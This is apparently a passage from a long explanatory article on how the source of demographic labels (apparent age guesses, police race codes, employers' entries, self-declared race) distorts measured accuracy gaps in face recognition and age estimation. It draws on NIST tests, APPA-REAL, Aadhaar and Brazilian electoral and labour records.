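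ChaLearn's *Dataset description* gives an average of about 38 guesses per photograph and a standard error of 0.3 for the average guess. The standard error estimates how much an average would vary if different people had guessed. But dividing the 260,656 guesses by the number of photographs gives 34 each. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) estimates that guesses for one face typically spread by about 4.2 years, which would give a standard error of 4.2 / √34, or about 0.7 years. APPA-REAL publishes every individual guess, so users can calculate the standard error for each face.

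Overall, the guesses are close to people's real ages. *The AgeGuess database* (2018) covers 4,335 photographs with a median of 34 guesses each, and the differences between the average guess and the real age centre near zero. In APPA-REAL, the average guess was also about 0.7 years closer to the real age than the best software that Agustsson and colleagues tested.

An average difference near zero hides errors that cancel out. Clapés, Bilici and colleagues (2018) found in *From apparent to real age* that people guessed too high for faces between about 10 and 30 and too low for older ones. Errors for individual faces can be very large. Guesses for one 75-year-old averaged 55, and those for a 55-year-old in an old photograph averaged 71. The annotator of the invented photograph, who put a 44-year-old at 35–39, guessed too low, as people typically do for faces of that age.

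The real ages may also contain errors. One person pictured in the AgeGuess database was born in 1877, so someone else must have supplied that date of birth.

### Makeup, expression, gender and ethnicity

Clapés and colleagues added labels for gender, ethnicity, makeup, facial expression and the period of the photograph, then compared apparent with real age in each group.

| Label | Photographs | How the guesses differed |
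|---|---|---|
| Female | 3,773 | Too high until about 20, then too low |
| Male | 3,818 | Too high until about 35, then too low |
| Makeup | 1,661 | Too high below 24, too low above 27 |
| Asian | 674 | Lower than for the other two ethnic groups between 15 and 55 |
| Afro-American | 231 | Higher than for Caucasian faces up to 25 |
| Neutral expression | 2,680 | Closer to real age than for other expressions |
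| Old photograph | 601 | Too high |

The largest consistent shift was for girls aged 13 to 18, who looked about five years older than they were. In a dataset labeled with apparent age, a typical 15-year-old girl would be recorded as 20. If an auditor used these labels to test whether a system protects minors, many teenage girls would be counted as adults, and the measured error rate for minors would mostly reflect boys and younger children.

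One annotator assigned all the added labels, so the table shows how guessed age varies with ethnicity as that annotator perceived it. The dataset contains 6,686 faces labelled Caucasian, about ten times as many as Asian faces and 29 times as many as Afro-American ones. Nobody recorded the guessers' ethnicity, so the study cannot show whether a group looks younger to everyone or only to guessers from other groups.

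The effects of makeup and gender are also hard to separate, because Clapés and colleagues examined one attribute at a time. Women are 99% of the people with makeup, and men are 73% of those without it. Part of the apparent effect of makeup may therefore come from differences in how people judge women and men.

The guessers' own gender seems to matter less. Women guessed slightly more accurately than men for both male and female faces, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dataset also lacks the guesser's gender for 58% of the guesses.

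Apparent age can be a more useful training label than real age, even when the goal is to predict real age. In *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019) trained the same model once on real ages and once on strangers' guesses. Its predictions of real age were off by an average of 10.4 years when trained on real ages and 9.2 years when trained on guesses. A likely reason is that some people look much older or younger than they are, so their real ages give the model misleading examples. After the researchers redesigned the model and added labels for gender, ethnicity, expression and makeup, the errors fell to 7.8 years with real ages and 7.5 with guesses. Apparent age still carries the biases in the table, so a model trained on it can learn to overestimate the ages of teenage girls.

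### When people misstate their age

A self-reported age is more reliable than a guess if the person has no reason to lie, but in official records people often do. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, which holds about 1.5 billion identities. A child under five can enrol without fingerprints or iris scans, so some people understate a child's age. Others falsely claim to be 18 to vote, drive or work, or 60 to draw a pension early.

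A national audit of India's social assistance programme found that it had paid more than 95,000 people who did not meet its age limits, including 57,394 people under 60 who received old-age pensions and 5,380 under 18 who received disability benefits. These figures do not show how many people lied, because a clerk can also enter a wrong date or approve a claim that breaks the rules, but the errors do cluster around the ages at which people become eligible for benefits.

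Casual Conversations also gave people an incentive to misstate their age, though a milder one. Meta paid participants and accepted only adults, so a 17-year-old who wanted the money had a reason to say 18. Hazirbas and colleagues describe no check of the stated ages against documents. False ages of this kind are probably rare, and they would have little effect on a comparison between people aged 18–30 and people over 45. They would matter much more in a test of whether software can tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

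Athar and colleagues trained software on 1.45 million Aadhaar photographs to flag suspicious ages for a human to review. The difficulty is that the training labels are the declared dates of birth, which are the very records under suspicion. These are administrative labels, although many began as a statement by the person or a parent. The researchers reduced the influence of false dates by changing the penalty for errors during training. By the end, the penalty for a difference of d years between the declared and the estimated age was:

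penalty = 1 − exp(−d² / 18)

The penalty is 0.39 for a difference of 3 years, 0.996 for 10 years and almost 1 for 20 years. A person who overstated their age by 20 years therefore has hardly more influence on the software than one who overstated it by 10. Small misstatements, such as a 58-year-old claiming to be 60, still have almost their full influence.

The finished software's estimates differed from the declared age by 2.94 years on average. With a simple cut-off at 60, it classified 21.4% of the people recorded as 60 or older as younger than 60, far too many for it to overrule a document. Athar and colleagues therefore use it only to select cases for review, and the declared age stands unless an official finds a reason to change it.

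The average difference was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women. Athar and colleagues suggest that cosmetics and styling may make women's ages harder to estimate, which fits the results from APPA-REAL. But the same gap would appear if women's recorded dates of birth were less accurate than men's, and the declared ages alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

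## NIST's face recognition tests: labels from police and immigration records

The most cited measurements of demographic differences in face recognition use labels from police and immigration files. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The tests were done for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that regularly tests such software. The labels for sex, age, race and country of birth came with the photographs and are all administrative.

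These tests concern recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Gender Shades tested gender classification, although Grother and colleagues note that people often cite it as evidence about recognition. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. In a false match, it links photographs of two different people, and in a missed match, it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

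NIST used official records because false matches are so rare that measuring them takes very large collections of photos. In its tests by country of birth, Grother and colleagues set each threshold to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The 345 volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility, who stated their own race, form 59,340 different pairs, and software at that setting would falsely match about two of them. The immigration portraits gave NIST 195 billion comparisons.

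| Collection | Labels | Main use in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots, 2002–2017 | Sex, age, race | Errors by race and sex |
| Portraits of applicants for immigration benefits | Sex, age, country of birth | False matches by country, sex and age |
| Visa photographs | Sex, age, country of birth | False matches by age |
| Border crossing photographs | Sex, age, country of birth | Missed matches by country |

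### Race codes in police photographs

The mugshots' race labels follow an FBI standard for exchanging biometric records, which allows five codes. An annex to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) gives each code's definition and how often it occurs in the mugshots.

| Code | Who it covers | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| W | "Caucasian", and anyone of Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American or other Spanish origin, whatever their race | 60.2% |
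| B | People with origins in the Black racial groups of Africa | 33.3% |
| A | Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Filipino, Indian and Indonesian people, and Pacific Islanders | 1.1% |
| I | American Indians and Alaska Natives | 0.7% |
| U | People "of indeterminable race" | 1.4% |

Another 3.2% of the photographs have no race label, and about 0.1% have one of 17 labels that the standard does not define.

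The list has no Hispanic or multiracial code. A Cuban with African ancestry fits both B and W, and someone with a Black mother and a White father must be recorded under one parent's code. The American Indian in the invented photograph, whose arrest record lists them as Hispanic, would be coded W.

NIST says it is unclear whether people stated their own sex or the officer assigned it, and the annex does not identify who chose the race code. Interviews by Finlay and colleagues suggest that the arresting officer usually chose it. The code U also suggests that an observer chose the code, because people rarely find their own race indeterminable.

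### What the codes do to the measured gaps

For the mugshots, Grother and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that comparisons between different White men produced one false match in 10,000. At that threshold, an algorithm from Imperial College London produced false matches 68 times as often for American Indian women and 47 times as often for American Indian men. Most algorithms also had higher false match rates for Black and Asian women than for White men, often by a factor of ten or more.

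Since W includes Hispanic men, the baseline for all these gaps is a mixed group. The tests by country of birth allow a rough estimate of the effect. Among men aged 35 to 50, the Imperial College algorithm falsely matched two Polish men about 34 times per million comparisons, two Mexican men about 710 times, and a Polish man with a Mexican man about once. If a quarter of the men coded W are Hispanic and falsely match one another as often as Mexican men do, and the rest match like Polish men, then random pairs of men coded W would falsely match about 64 times per million comparisons, nearly twice the rate for Polish men.

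| Pair of men coded W | Comparisons per million | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Hispanic | 562,500 | 19 |
| Both Hispanic | 62,500 | 44 |
| One Hispanic | 375,000 | 1 |
| All pairs | 1,000,000 | 64 |

The rate for all men coded W would be nearly twice the rate for non-Hispanic White men. Leaving Hispanic men out of the comparison would raise the 68-fold gap for American Indian women to roughly 128-fold. The single W figure would also hide how much more often the software confuses Hispanic men with one another. These results depend on the invented share of Hispanic men. If it were below about 9%, the W rate would be slightly lower than the non-Hispanic White rate, because the software hardly ever confuses men from different groups.

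Coding errors matter most for the smallest groups. The mugshots include about 74,000 people coded I (American Indian) and 8 million coded W (White). If clerks had entered I by mistake for one White person in 200, those 40,000 people would make up more than half of the American Indian group. Only about a fifth of the comparisons within the group would then be between two American Indians, so the measured false match rate would be far too low.

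Officers' guesses could also push the rate up. The FBI's definition of code I requires tribal affiliation or community recognition, which an officer cannot see. If officers use the code only for people who fit their idea of an American Indian, the people in the group will look more alike, and software will be more likely to confuse them. This kind of selection happened in the veterans' health records, where staff recorded most American Indians as White. The true gap for people who would call themselves American Indian could therefore be larger or smaller than 68-fold.

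### Country of birth as a stand-in

NIST had no race labels for the immigration and border photographs, so Grother and colleagues used country of birth instead. They kept 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration and sorted them into seven regions. NIST calls birthplace a reasonable proxy for race in these countries but acknowledges that this is truer of Japan than of Mexico. It adds that readers can use the results by country without treating them as results about race.

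The selection excludes the United States, so these photographs cannot show how software performs on Black and White Americans. Individual labels can also mislead, since a person born in Kenya to Indian parents is labeled East African.

Birthplace sometimes separates people whom the software treats alike. The Imperial College algorithm falsely matched a Haitian man with a Ghanaian man about 210 times per million comparisons, and two Haitian men 230 times. Most Haitians have African ancestors, so an ancestry label would have put many of them with West Africans. A region can also combine people whom the software easily tells apart. NIST put Iran in South Asia, but the algorithm falsely matched two Indian men 260 times per million comparisons and an Indian man with an Iranian man only 23 times. NIST says it could have made Iran and Iraq a separate group.

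Ethnic mixture within a country usually makes its false match rate look too low. About 85% of Vietnamese people are Kinh, and the rest belong to at least 50 other groups. If the photographs have the same mixture, both people are Kinh in 72% of random pairs (0.85 × 0.85). Even if the software never made a false match in the other 28%, the rate for Kinh pairs would be only 1.4 times the rate for the whole country. For pairs of the same sex and country, the algorithm's rate was 0.0024 for Vietnam and 0.000046 for Poland, a fifty-fold difference that mixture of this kind cannot explain.

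The results from the mugshots and the immigration photographs also support each other. Their labels come from different officials using different categories, yet most algorithms had elevated false match rates for Black Americans and for people born in West and East Africa. Some algorithms developed in China did not have the usual increase in false match rates for East Asian faces.

In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches, while in the border photographs people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues attribute this difference to image quality, because border cameras work quickly and in poor conditions. That is the most likely explanation, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera, because Black Americans and people born in Africa or the Caribbean are different populations.

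### What NIST says about label error

Grother and colleagues considered whether identity errors could have produced the largest gaps. If the police had filed one person under two identities, a correct match between the two files would count as a false match. They discounted this explanation for American Indians because fingerprints support the identities in the database.

A rough calculation suggests that duplicate identities explain little of the high false match rate for American Indian women. The mugshots include about 25,000 of these women. Even if each had a second identity, a random comparison would pair a woman with her own duplicate about once in 25,000 times, a rate of 0.00004. The measured false match rate was 0.0068, about 170 times as high.

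They also suspected mislabelled data when almost every algorithm gave its highest false match rate for Somali faces. They rejected the idea for three reasons:

- The figure for men rested on 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 people.
- Rates were also high between Somali and Ethiopian faces, and the same person is unlikely to have files under both nationalities.
- Average similarity scores were high as well, so a few duplicates could not account for the result.

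Fingerprints can show that two photographs are of the same person, but not that the race code is right, so an officer's wrong guess about someone's race would pass all these checks. Grother and colleagues removed photographs with a missing or unknown race, but any wrong codes remained.

Tests of one-to-many search, in which the software searches a large database for a face, depend even more on the police codes, because NIST (2019) used a single FBI database of 1.6 million domestic mugshots for them.

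### Groups in the current tests

NIST now runs these tests as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the current false match tables cover comparisons between two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. For each algorithm, NIST reports the highest and lowest rates among the 50 groups and the ratio between them. It also compares the rates for people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with those for people born in Eastern Europe, for women with men, and for people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35.

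The page says the tables show differences by "age, sex, and race", but none of them uses a race label. Using the East African figure for Black people in general would apply it to many people with no connection to East Africa. The 2019 results suggest this would be a mistake, because algorithms confused West Africans with Kenyans far more often than with Ethiopians or Somalis.

NIST also now sets each threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, so the baseline for these tables no longer depends on whom the police coded as White. Grouping people by region still blurs the results. If South Asia still includes Iran, as it did in 2019, pairing Indians with Iranians will lower the region's false match rate.

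Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms changed in the latest results, but the gaps between groups persisted. NIST says that false matches vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and names under-representation in training data as one possible cause. Missed matches depend much more on image quality, and poor lighting or a badly angled camera alone can create a gap.

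### MEDS and MORPH

The Multiple Encounter Dataset (MEDS), a police collection that researchers use, shares the weaknesses of NIST's mugshots. NIST distributes MEDS and takes its published examples of mugshots from it. A third party assigned each person's race, so the labels are not self-reported, but the third party could be an arresting officer, a clerk or someone who later looked at the photograph. A researcher who combined MEDS with photographs of volunteers who had stated their own race would be mixing assigned and self-reported labels.

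Because MORPH has several photographs of many people, a user can look for errors by checking whether a person's race, sex and date of birth stay the same from one picture to the next. One study that Grother and colleagues describe used 42,620 MORPH pictures of 10,350 African Americans and 10,611 pictures of 2,769 White people, about four per person.

Conflicting entries prove that at least one is wrong, or that the person gave different answers. Matching entries prove much less. Suppose officers choose between two race codes afresh at every arrest and make a mistake 5% of the time. The share of people with four pictures whose codes conflict would be:

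1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴ = 18.5%

If officers instead copied the code from the first arrest, no one's records would conflict, but 5% of people would still have the wrong code. A low count of inconsistencies can therefore result from either careful work or copying.

Dates of birth matter more in MORPH because researchers use it to study ageing. If a man's 2003 record gives 1970 as his year of birth and his 2005 record gives 1975, his labelled age falls from 33 to 30 in two years, which a simple check would catch. If he was born in 1970 but both records gave 1975, his labelled age would rise normally between the pictures and both labels would be five years too low. Software trained on those labels would learn the correct pace of his ageing but underestimate his age.

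### Telling a stated answer from an officer's guess

A race field in a police database contains one code, whether the person answered a question or an officer glanced at them. It has no record of competing votes, as crowdsourced labels sometimes do, so a guess can easily pass for something the person said. Official records can also be self-reported, as those of Brazilian electoral candidates are. To tell which kind a record is, a user needs to know:

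- who first filled in the field, and whether they asked the person or looked at them
- whether later entries repeat the question or copy the first answer
- which options the form offered, and whether another agency converted the answers to its own codes
- whether the person could see the entry and correct it.

Converting even a genuine self-report to a standard code can lose what the person said. If a man tells a booking officer that he is Mexican, the FBI standard codes him as W, and that code doesn't show that he said Mexican.

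In NIST's mugshots, 3.9% of people have neither a sex nor a race label, and almost nobody has a race label without a sex label. This suggests that the police or the FBI left out or lost the whole set of details for the 3.9%, because people who decline to state their race would usually still have a recorded sex. Another 1.7% have a recorded sex but an unknown race. Some of them may have refused to state their race, but the codes do not distinguish a refusal from an officer who could not decide.

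## Brazil: stated race, employers' labels and skin tone from photographs

Brazil has two official records of race that cover many of the same people. Candidates for political office state their own race when they register. Employers enter a race for each worker in a yearly report to the labour ministry, and for a long time they rarely asked the worker. Sant’Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, linked the two records for about 330,000 people who had a formal private-sector job between 2003 and 2015 and ran for office between 2014 and 2024. They also calculated each person's skin tone from the official photographs that voting machines display.

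About 90% of candidates run for municipal councils, usually a part-time role, and 15% of all candidates win. The sample is therefore closer to the ordinary workforce than to professional politicians, although three quarters are men and the wage gap between White and non-White workers is about ten points smaller than among other workers.

### Three labels for each person

Candidates choose from the five census categories. Sant'Anna and colleagues compared candidates who chose *branco* (White) with those who chose *preto* (Black) or *pardo*, and left out the small Asian and Indigenous groups. For candidates who had run several times, the researchers used the most frequent answer.

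The employer's label came from a personnel officer or, in a small firm, often the owner. The ministry's manual gave no guidance on the race field, and nobody systematically checked the entries. Personnel managers told the researchers that firms usually judged race from the photograph taken at hiring or asked the worker's manager. The official record therefore mostly contains perceived labels. Since 2023 employers have had to collect the worker's own answer, so the field probably now contains self-reported labels.

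For skin tone, software found the skin in each photograph and sorted its pixels into five colour clusters. It dropped the two smallest, which often contain shadows, eyes or lips, and averaged the lightness of the rest. About half the photographs were in greyscale. The results correlated at 0.39 with the average ratings that Brazilian survey respondents gave 4,826 of the candidates, while the respondents' own ratings correlated at 0.37 with one another. The software agreed with the respondents about as weakly as they agreed among themselves.

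### Where the labels disagree

The table gives the share of all records in each combination, counting each year of work separately.

| | Employer recorded White | Employer recorded non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Declared White | 45.2% | 9.7% |
| Declared non-White | 17.8% | 27.3% |

Workers' self-declared race and their employers' label conflict in 28% of records. In most of these, the employer recorded a self-declared non-White worker as White. Employers did this for 40% of self-declared non-White workers, but recorded only 18% of self-declared White workers as non-White.

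When a worker changed jobs, the new employer recorded a different race 23% of the time. In the full register of about 49 million workers, differences between firms accounted for 26–30% of the variation in recorded race, depending on the method, and workers' lasting characteristics for only 31–47%. Some firms tended to record people as White and others as non-White, much as individual raters favour different parts of a skin tone scale.

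Sant'Anna and colleagues argue that carelessness cannot explain all the conflicts over race, because employers' entries for gender conflicted with the candidates' own in only 2% of records. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since the work card that new employees had to present listed their gender but not their race, so employers could copy gender but had to judge race. Better evidence is that the conflicts over race were concentrated among people with medium skin tones, whereas careless entries would have affected people of all skin tones.

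At the same skin tone, age and gender, university graduates were also 10 percentage points more likely to be recorded as White by their employers than people without a high-school education. Among people in the same firm and occupation, the difference was 3 points. The 10-point estimate may be somewhat too high because the photographs measure skin tone imprecisely. If graduates have lighter skin on average, part of the effect of skin tone will be attributed to education, just as part of the effect of lightness was attributed to race in the simulated audit with poor lightness data.

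Location mattered even more. Employers in the South were 58 points less likely than those in the North to record a worker as non-White, given the same skin tone, age, gender and education.

But workers' own declarations followed the same patterns. At equal skin tone, graduates were 16 percentage points less likely than the least educated to declare themselves non-White, a larger difference than in the employers' labels. Using self-reported race therefore does not remove the influence of social status from a dataset.

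### The wage gap under each label

Sant'Anna and colleagues calculated how much less non-White workers earned under each definition. In the last column, they compare only people of the same gender, age and education in the same firm and occupation.

| Comparison | All workers | Same job and background |
|---|---|---|
| Declared non-White, against declared White | 16.3% | 1.9% |
| Employer recorded non-White, against recorded White | 14.8% | 2.1% |
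| Skin one standard deviation darker | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Skin tone gap, rescaled to the employer's label | 23.5% | 8.0% |

These percentages are differences in the logarithm of wages, which slightly overstate the larger gaps. For example, the 23.5% gap corresponds to wages about 21% lower.

Across all workers, the pay gap is slightly wider by declared race than by the employer's label. Within the same job, the two gaps are too close to tell apart. When the researchers included both labels in one comparison within jobs, each was separately associated with a pay gap, 1.5% for declared race and 1.7% for the employer's label. Two people who both call themselves White can therefore earn different amounts in the same job if their employer sees only one of them as White.

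The skin tone gap looks small partly because it uses a different unit. People who declared themselves non-White had skin only 0.62 standard deviations darker on average than those who declared themselves White, so skin tone alone would predict a wage gap of about 1.6%. Noise in the photographs also shrinks the estimate. Among people with several photographs, skin one standard deviation darker was associated with 5.1% lower wages. The figure rose to 11.4% after the researchers used half of each person's photographs to correct for noise in the other half.

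People whose skin was one standard deviation darker were 11 percentage points more likely to be recorded as non-White by their employer and earned 2.6% less. Dividing 2.6 by 0.11 gives the figure in the last row of the table, about 23.5%. This would be the effect of the employer's label on pay only if skin tone affected wages solely through that label. Sant'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because employers may react to skin tone directly.

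They also warn against reading the last column as the part of the gap due to discrimination. Education affects both pay and whom employers see as White, so comparing graduates only with graduates removes some of the differences in perceived race that the comparison is supposed to measure.

### How mislabelling changes a measured gap

The simplest case is one in which some labels are plain mistakes. Suppose a system fails on a share a of group A and a share b of group B. Of the people labelled A, a share p truly belong to A, and of the people labelled B, a share q truly belong to B. If mislabelled people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group, the measured rates are:

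measured rate for A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

measured rate for B = q × b + (1 − q) × a

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

If the true error rates are 10% and 2%, and p = 0.80 and q = 0.93, the measured rates are 8.4% and 2.56%. The measured gap is 5.8 points, 0.73 times the true gap of 8 points. If p + q = 1, the measured gap is zero, and if p + q is less than 1, the group with the lower true error rate appears to have the higher one.

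p and q also depend on the size of the groups, which is why coding errors in NIST's mugshots matter most for the smallest groups. Suppose annotators label 95% of each group correctly. If the groups are equally large, p and q are both 0.95 and the measured gap is 7.2 points instead of 8. If A is a tenth of the people, mislabelled members of B make up about a third of those labelled A, so p falls to 0.68, q is 0.99 and the measured gap is 5.4 points.

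The Brazilian records can be used to test the formula's assumption, with wages in place of error rates. The test treats declared race as the true label and the employer's entry as an imperfect copy. Of the workers whom employers recorded as non-White, 73.7% had declared themselves non-White, and of those recorded as White, 71.7% had declared themselves White. The factor is therefore 0.737 + 0.717 − 1 = 0.454, so a wage gap of 16.3% by declared race should shrink to 7.4% by employers' labels. Sant'Anna and colleagues measured a gap of 14.8% with employers' labels, twice the predicted size.

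The assumption fails because employers' labels are related to pay. Together, the two wage gaps imply that, among workers who declared the same race, those whom employers recorded as non-White earned about 9% less on average. An analyst who had only the employers' labels and tried to correct for mislabelling by dividing 14.8% by 0.454 would get 33%, double the gap by declared race.

Collecting more labels per person does not fix this either. Averaging the entries from all of a worker's employers and correcting for the remaining noise raised the factor from 0.454 to 0.66. Random disagreement between employers therefore explains some of the conflict with declared race, but much of the conflict remains when employers agree.

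### When perceived labels give the larger gap

Perceived labels can also make a gap wider. Suppose 100 people identify as A, and strangers see 80 of them as A and 20 as B. A system fails on 12% of the 80 and 2% of the 20. It also fails on 2% of the people who identify as B, all of whom strangers see as B. The gap in failure rates is then 8 percentage points by self-reported label and 10 by perceived label.

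| Label | Error rate for A | Error rate for B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | (80 × 12% + 20 × 2%) / 100 = 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| Perceived | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

If group B also has 100 people, p is 1 and q is 100 / 120 = 0.83, so the formula gives a perceived gap of 6.7 points. The actual gap is 10 points because the system responds to appearance, so the 20 people whom strangers place in B get B's low error rate.

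Both figures are correct, because the labels record different dimensions of race. The 8-point gap shows how much worse the system works for people who identify as A, which matters to an organisation that represents them or a regulator that protects them. The 10-point gap shows how much its performance varies with how people look, which is more useful to an engineer searching for the cause. Similarly, Sant’Anna and colleagues consider declared race more suitable for studying inequality in general, including the effects of social networks and past discrimination, and the employer's label more suitable for studying how employers treat people.

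An auditor with only one kind of label cannot calculate the gap for the other kind. In this example, the gap based on self-reported labels would still be 8 points if the system failed on 10% of everyone who identifies as A, whatever they looked like.

### UFPR-PEs: declared race in a face benchmark

Brazil's electoral records also supply the labels for UFPR-PEs, the benchmark of politicians that Diano and colleagues released in August 2026. It has 70,861 official portraits, one per person, and 547,519 face images of 5,103 of these politicians, taken from 10,811 public videos cut to 30 seconds each. The videos are compressed and often blurred, and the team deliberately kept the difficult images.

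Software looked for each politician in the videos by comparing every detected face with the politician's official portrait and keeping those with a similarity score of at least 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. A second pass with a lower threshold recovered faces that resembled the ones already selected. Team members then reviewed every frame, removed wrong faces and restored the politician's face where the software had missed it.

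Diano and colleagues tested one widely used type of face recognition model. The task was to match each video image to the right person among all 70,861 portraits. They divided the images into three levels of difficulty, based on how similar each image was to the politician's portrait.

| Difficulty | Similarity to portrait | Images | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.60 or more | 240,085 | 99.97% |
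| Medium | Between 0.30 and 0.60 | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 0.30 or less | 27,426 | 19.10% |

All race groups had nearly perfect results on the easy and medium images. On the hard ones, the model identified White politicians most often, followed by the Black and *parda* groups, which had nearly the same results. It did worst on the yellow (the census category for Asian people) and Indigenous groups. In a second test, in which the person in the video might not be among the portraits, the Indigenous group had the highest accuracy and the yellow group the lowest.

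The change may be partly because these two groups are small. They make up 0.4% and 0.6% of Brazil's population, so if the 5,103 politicians mirrored the census, only about 20 would be yellow and 31 Indigenous. A few people with poor videos could then determine a group's rank.

The definition of difficulty also hides part of any gap between groups. An image counts as hard if it has a low similarity to the right portrait, which is also what makes the model choose the wrong one. Suppose the model identified 19% of hard images in each of two groups, but 10% of the first group's images were hard and 5% of the second's. Its accuracy on hard images would be equal, yet it would fail on about 8% of the first group's images and 4% of the second's. The share of each group's images that are hard therefore matters as much as the model's accuracy on them. Hard images are 5% of the benchmark but account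 for nearly nine in ten of the model's errors.

Diano and colleagues chose electoral records partly because self-declared labels avoid the noise that annotators add. But they advise users to treat the labels as administrative self-declarations, because quotas and campaign money may influence what candidates declare. Sant’Anna and colleagues found that candidates who ran more than once between 2014 and 2024 switched between White and non-White from one election to the next in 16% of cases.

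### When a declaration brings money

Candidates have had to declare their race since 2014, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Sete deputados estaduais e dois federais mudam declaração de cor ou raça* (2026). Their declarations began to affect campaign funding in 2020, when new rules reserved a share of public funds for Black candidates, a group that includes both *pretos* and *pardos*. The minimum share is 30%, according to Miguel's *A dança das autodeclarações raciais nas eleições* (2026). Under a 2021 constitutional amendment, votes for Black candidates to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, count double between 2022 and 2030 in the formula that divides public funds among parties.

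Miguel reports that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle counted about 13,700 candidates in the 2026 election who had run before, of whom 2,136 (15.6%) had changed their declared race. The table gives the four most common changes.

| Change | Candidates | Effect on eligibility for the reserved funds |
|---|---|---|
| White to *pardo* | 828 | Gained |
| *Pardo* to White | 596 | Lost |
| *Pardo* to *preto* | 287 | None |
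| *Preto* to *pardo* | 271 | None |

Of the changes in the table, 42% made the candidate eligible for funding and 30% made the candidate ineligible, a net gain of 232 people for the funded categories. This gain is consistent with some candidates responding to the incentive, but if money were the only motive, nearly all changes would be from White to *pardo* or *preto*.

The share of candidates who change their declared race depends heavily on which candidates are in the denominator. Portal AZ's *De 2022 para 2026, 786 candidatos mudam declaração de raça ao TSE* (2026) gives only 4.5%, because it compared declarations with those from 2022 alone and divided by all 17,413 registrations filed by 12 August, including those of people who had not run in 2022.

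Some candidates may return to White to avoid criticism. Terra's *Após polêmica por se autodeclarar pardo, ACM Neto muda autodeclaração racial* (2026) describes a candidate for governor of Bahia who returned to White after a controversy over declaring himself *pardo*. Electoral courts have also begun to question changes. In Paraíba, they asked three candidates to explain why their declarations differed from earlier ones (PB Agora, *Três candidatos da PB mudam autodeclaração de cor, são notificados*, 2026). Like comparisons of repeated police entries in MORPH, these checks miss a false answer that never changes, and they give candidates a reason to repeat their previous answer.

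Other changes come from how candidates' offices fill in the form, so a field for self-declared race can contain an assistant's guess or a typing error. In Ceará, where 58 candidates (almost 10%) had changed their declared race, one state deputy had alternated between White and *parda* at every election from 2018 to 2026. She told Diário do Nordeste that her staff filled in the form and that she had not known of the earlier changes. A federal deputy blamed a typing error for his registration as *preto* (Macia, 2026, *Deputado se diz "preto" em registro de candidatura e alega erro*).

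The funding rules do not explain why employers' labels differ from declared race. When Sant’Anna and colleagues limited their comparison to jobs in 2015 and declarations from 2014 or 2016, before the rules existed, the labels still conflicted in 27.5% of cases. In this smaller sample, employers recorded 35% of self-declared non-White workers as White, compared with 40% overall. Later incentives could explain the difference, but the people in the two samples also differ.

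### Panels that judge by appearance

Public universities and federal civil service competitions in Brazil use panels of specialists to check the declared race of people who apply for reserved places. Each panel looks at the applicant's skin, hair and facial features and accepts or rejects the declaration. Elections have no such panel, but Miguel describes a study by Fernanda Portela Ferreira and Elda Coelho de Azevedo Bussinguer that simulated one.

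Five evaluators with experience of racial issues judged the official photographs of 135 federal deputies who had won seats in 2022 after declaring themselves *preto* or *pardo*. They confirmed 26 of the declarations, or 19%. They classified 108 deputies as White, of whom 102 had declared themselves *pardo* and six *preto*. In a separate 2026 study, researchers classified as White 1,331 Chamber candidates who had declared themselves *preto* or *pardo*, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo* (2026).

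The simulated panel rejected 80% of the declarations, twice the share of self-declared non-White workers whom employers recorded as White. False claims may be more common among deputies, who have more campaign money at stake than council candidates. But the five evaluators also saw only one photograph of each person, and all of them described themselves as Black. Ferreira and Bussinguer acknowledge both limits and consider meeting in person the better method. Social status may also have played a part. If evaluators see people in high positions as Whiter, as employers did with graduates, they would be especially likely to reject deputies in formal portraits.

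The best argument for panels is that the funds are meant to offset discrimination, which in Brazil depends more on appearance than ancestry. Lucas de Santana Módolo, whose work Miguel also describes, criticises candidates who cite a Black grandparent or a genetic test to justify their declaration. On this view, the policy should go by perceived race, even when someone whom everyone sees as White sincerely declares otherwise. The argument is weaker for *pardos*, who account for nearly all the conflicts. The category covers a wide range of appearances, and its boundary with White varies between regions, so two reasonable panels could reach opposite decisions about the same person.

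The choice of label greatly affects how well Congress appears to represent the country. After the 2022 election, *pretos* and *pardos* held 26% of seats in the Chamber by their own declarations and 5% by the panel's judgement. In the 2022 census, 55.5% of Brazilians declared themselves *preto* or *pardo*. Only the 26% is comparable with that figure, because the gap between the census and the panel's 5% is partly due to the different labels.

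The same problem could affect UFPR-PEs. Suppose that, as with these deputies, only 19% of its politicians who declared themselves *preto* or *pardo* looked it to others, and that none who declared themselves White did. If a model's errors depended only on appearance and it failed 5 percentage points more often on people who looked *preto* or *pardo*, the gap measured with declared race would be about 1 point (0.19 × 5).

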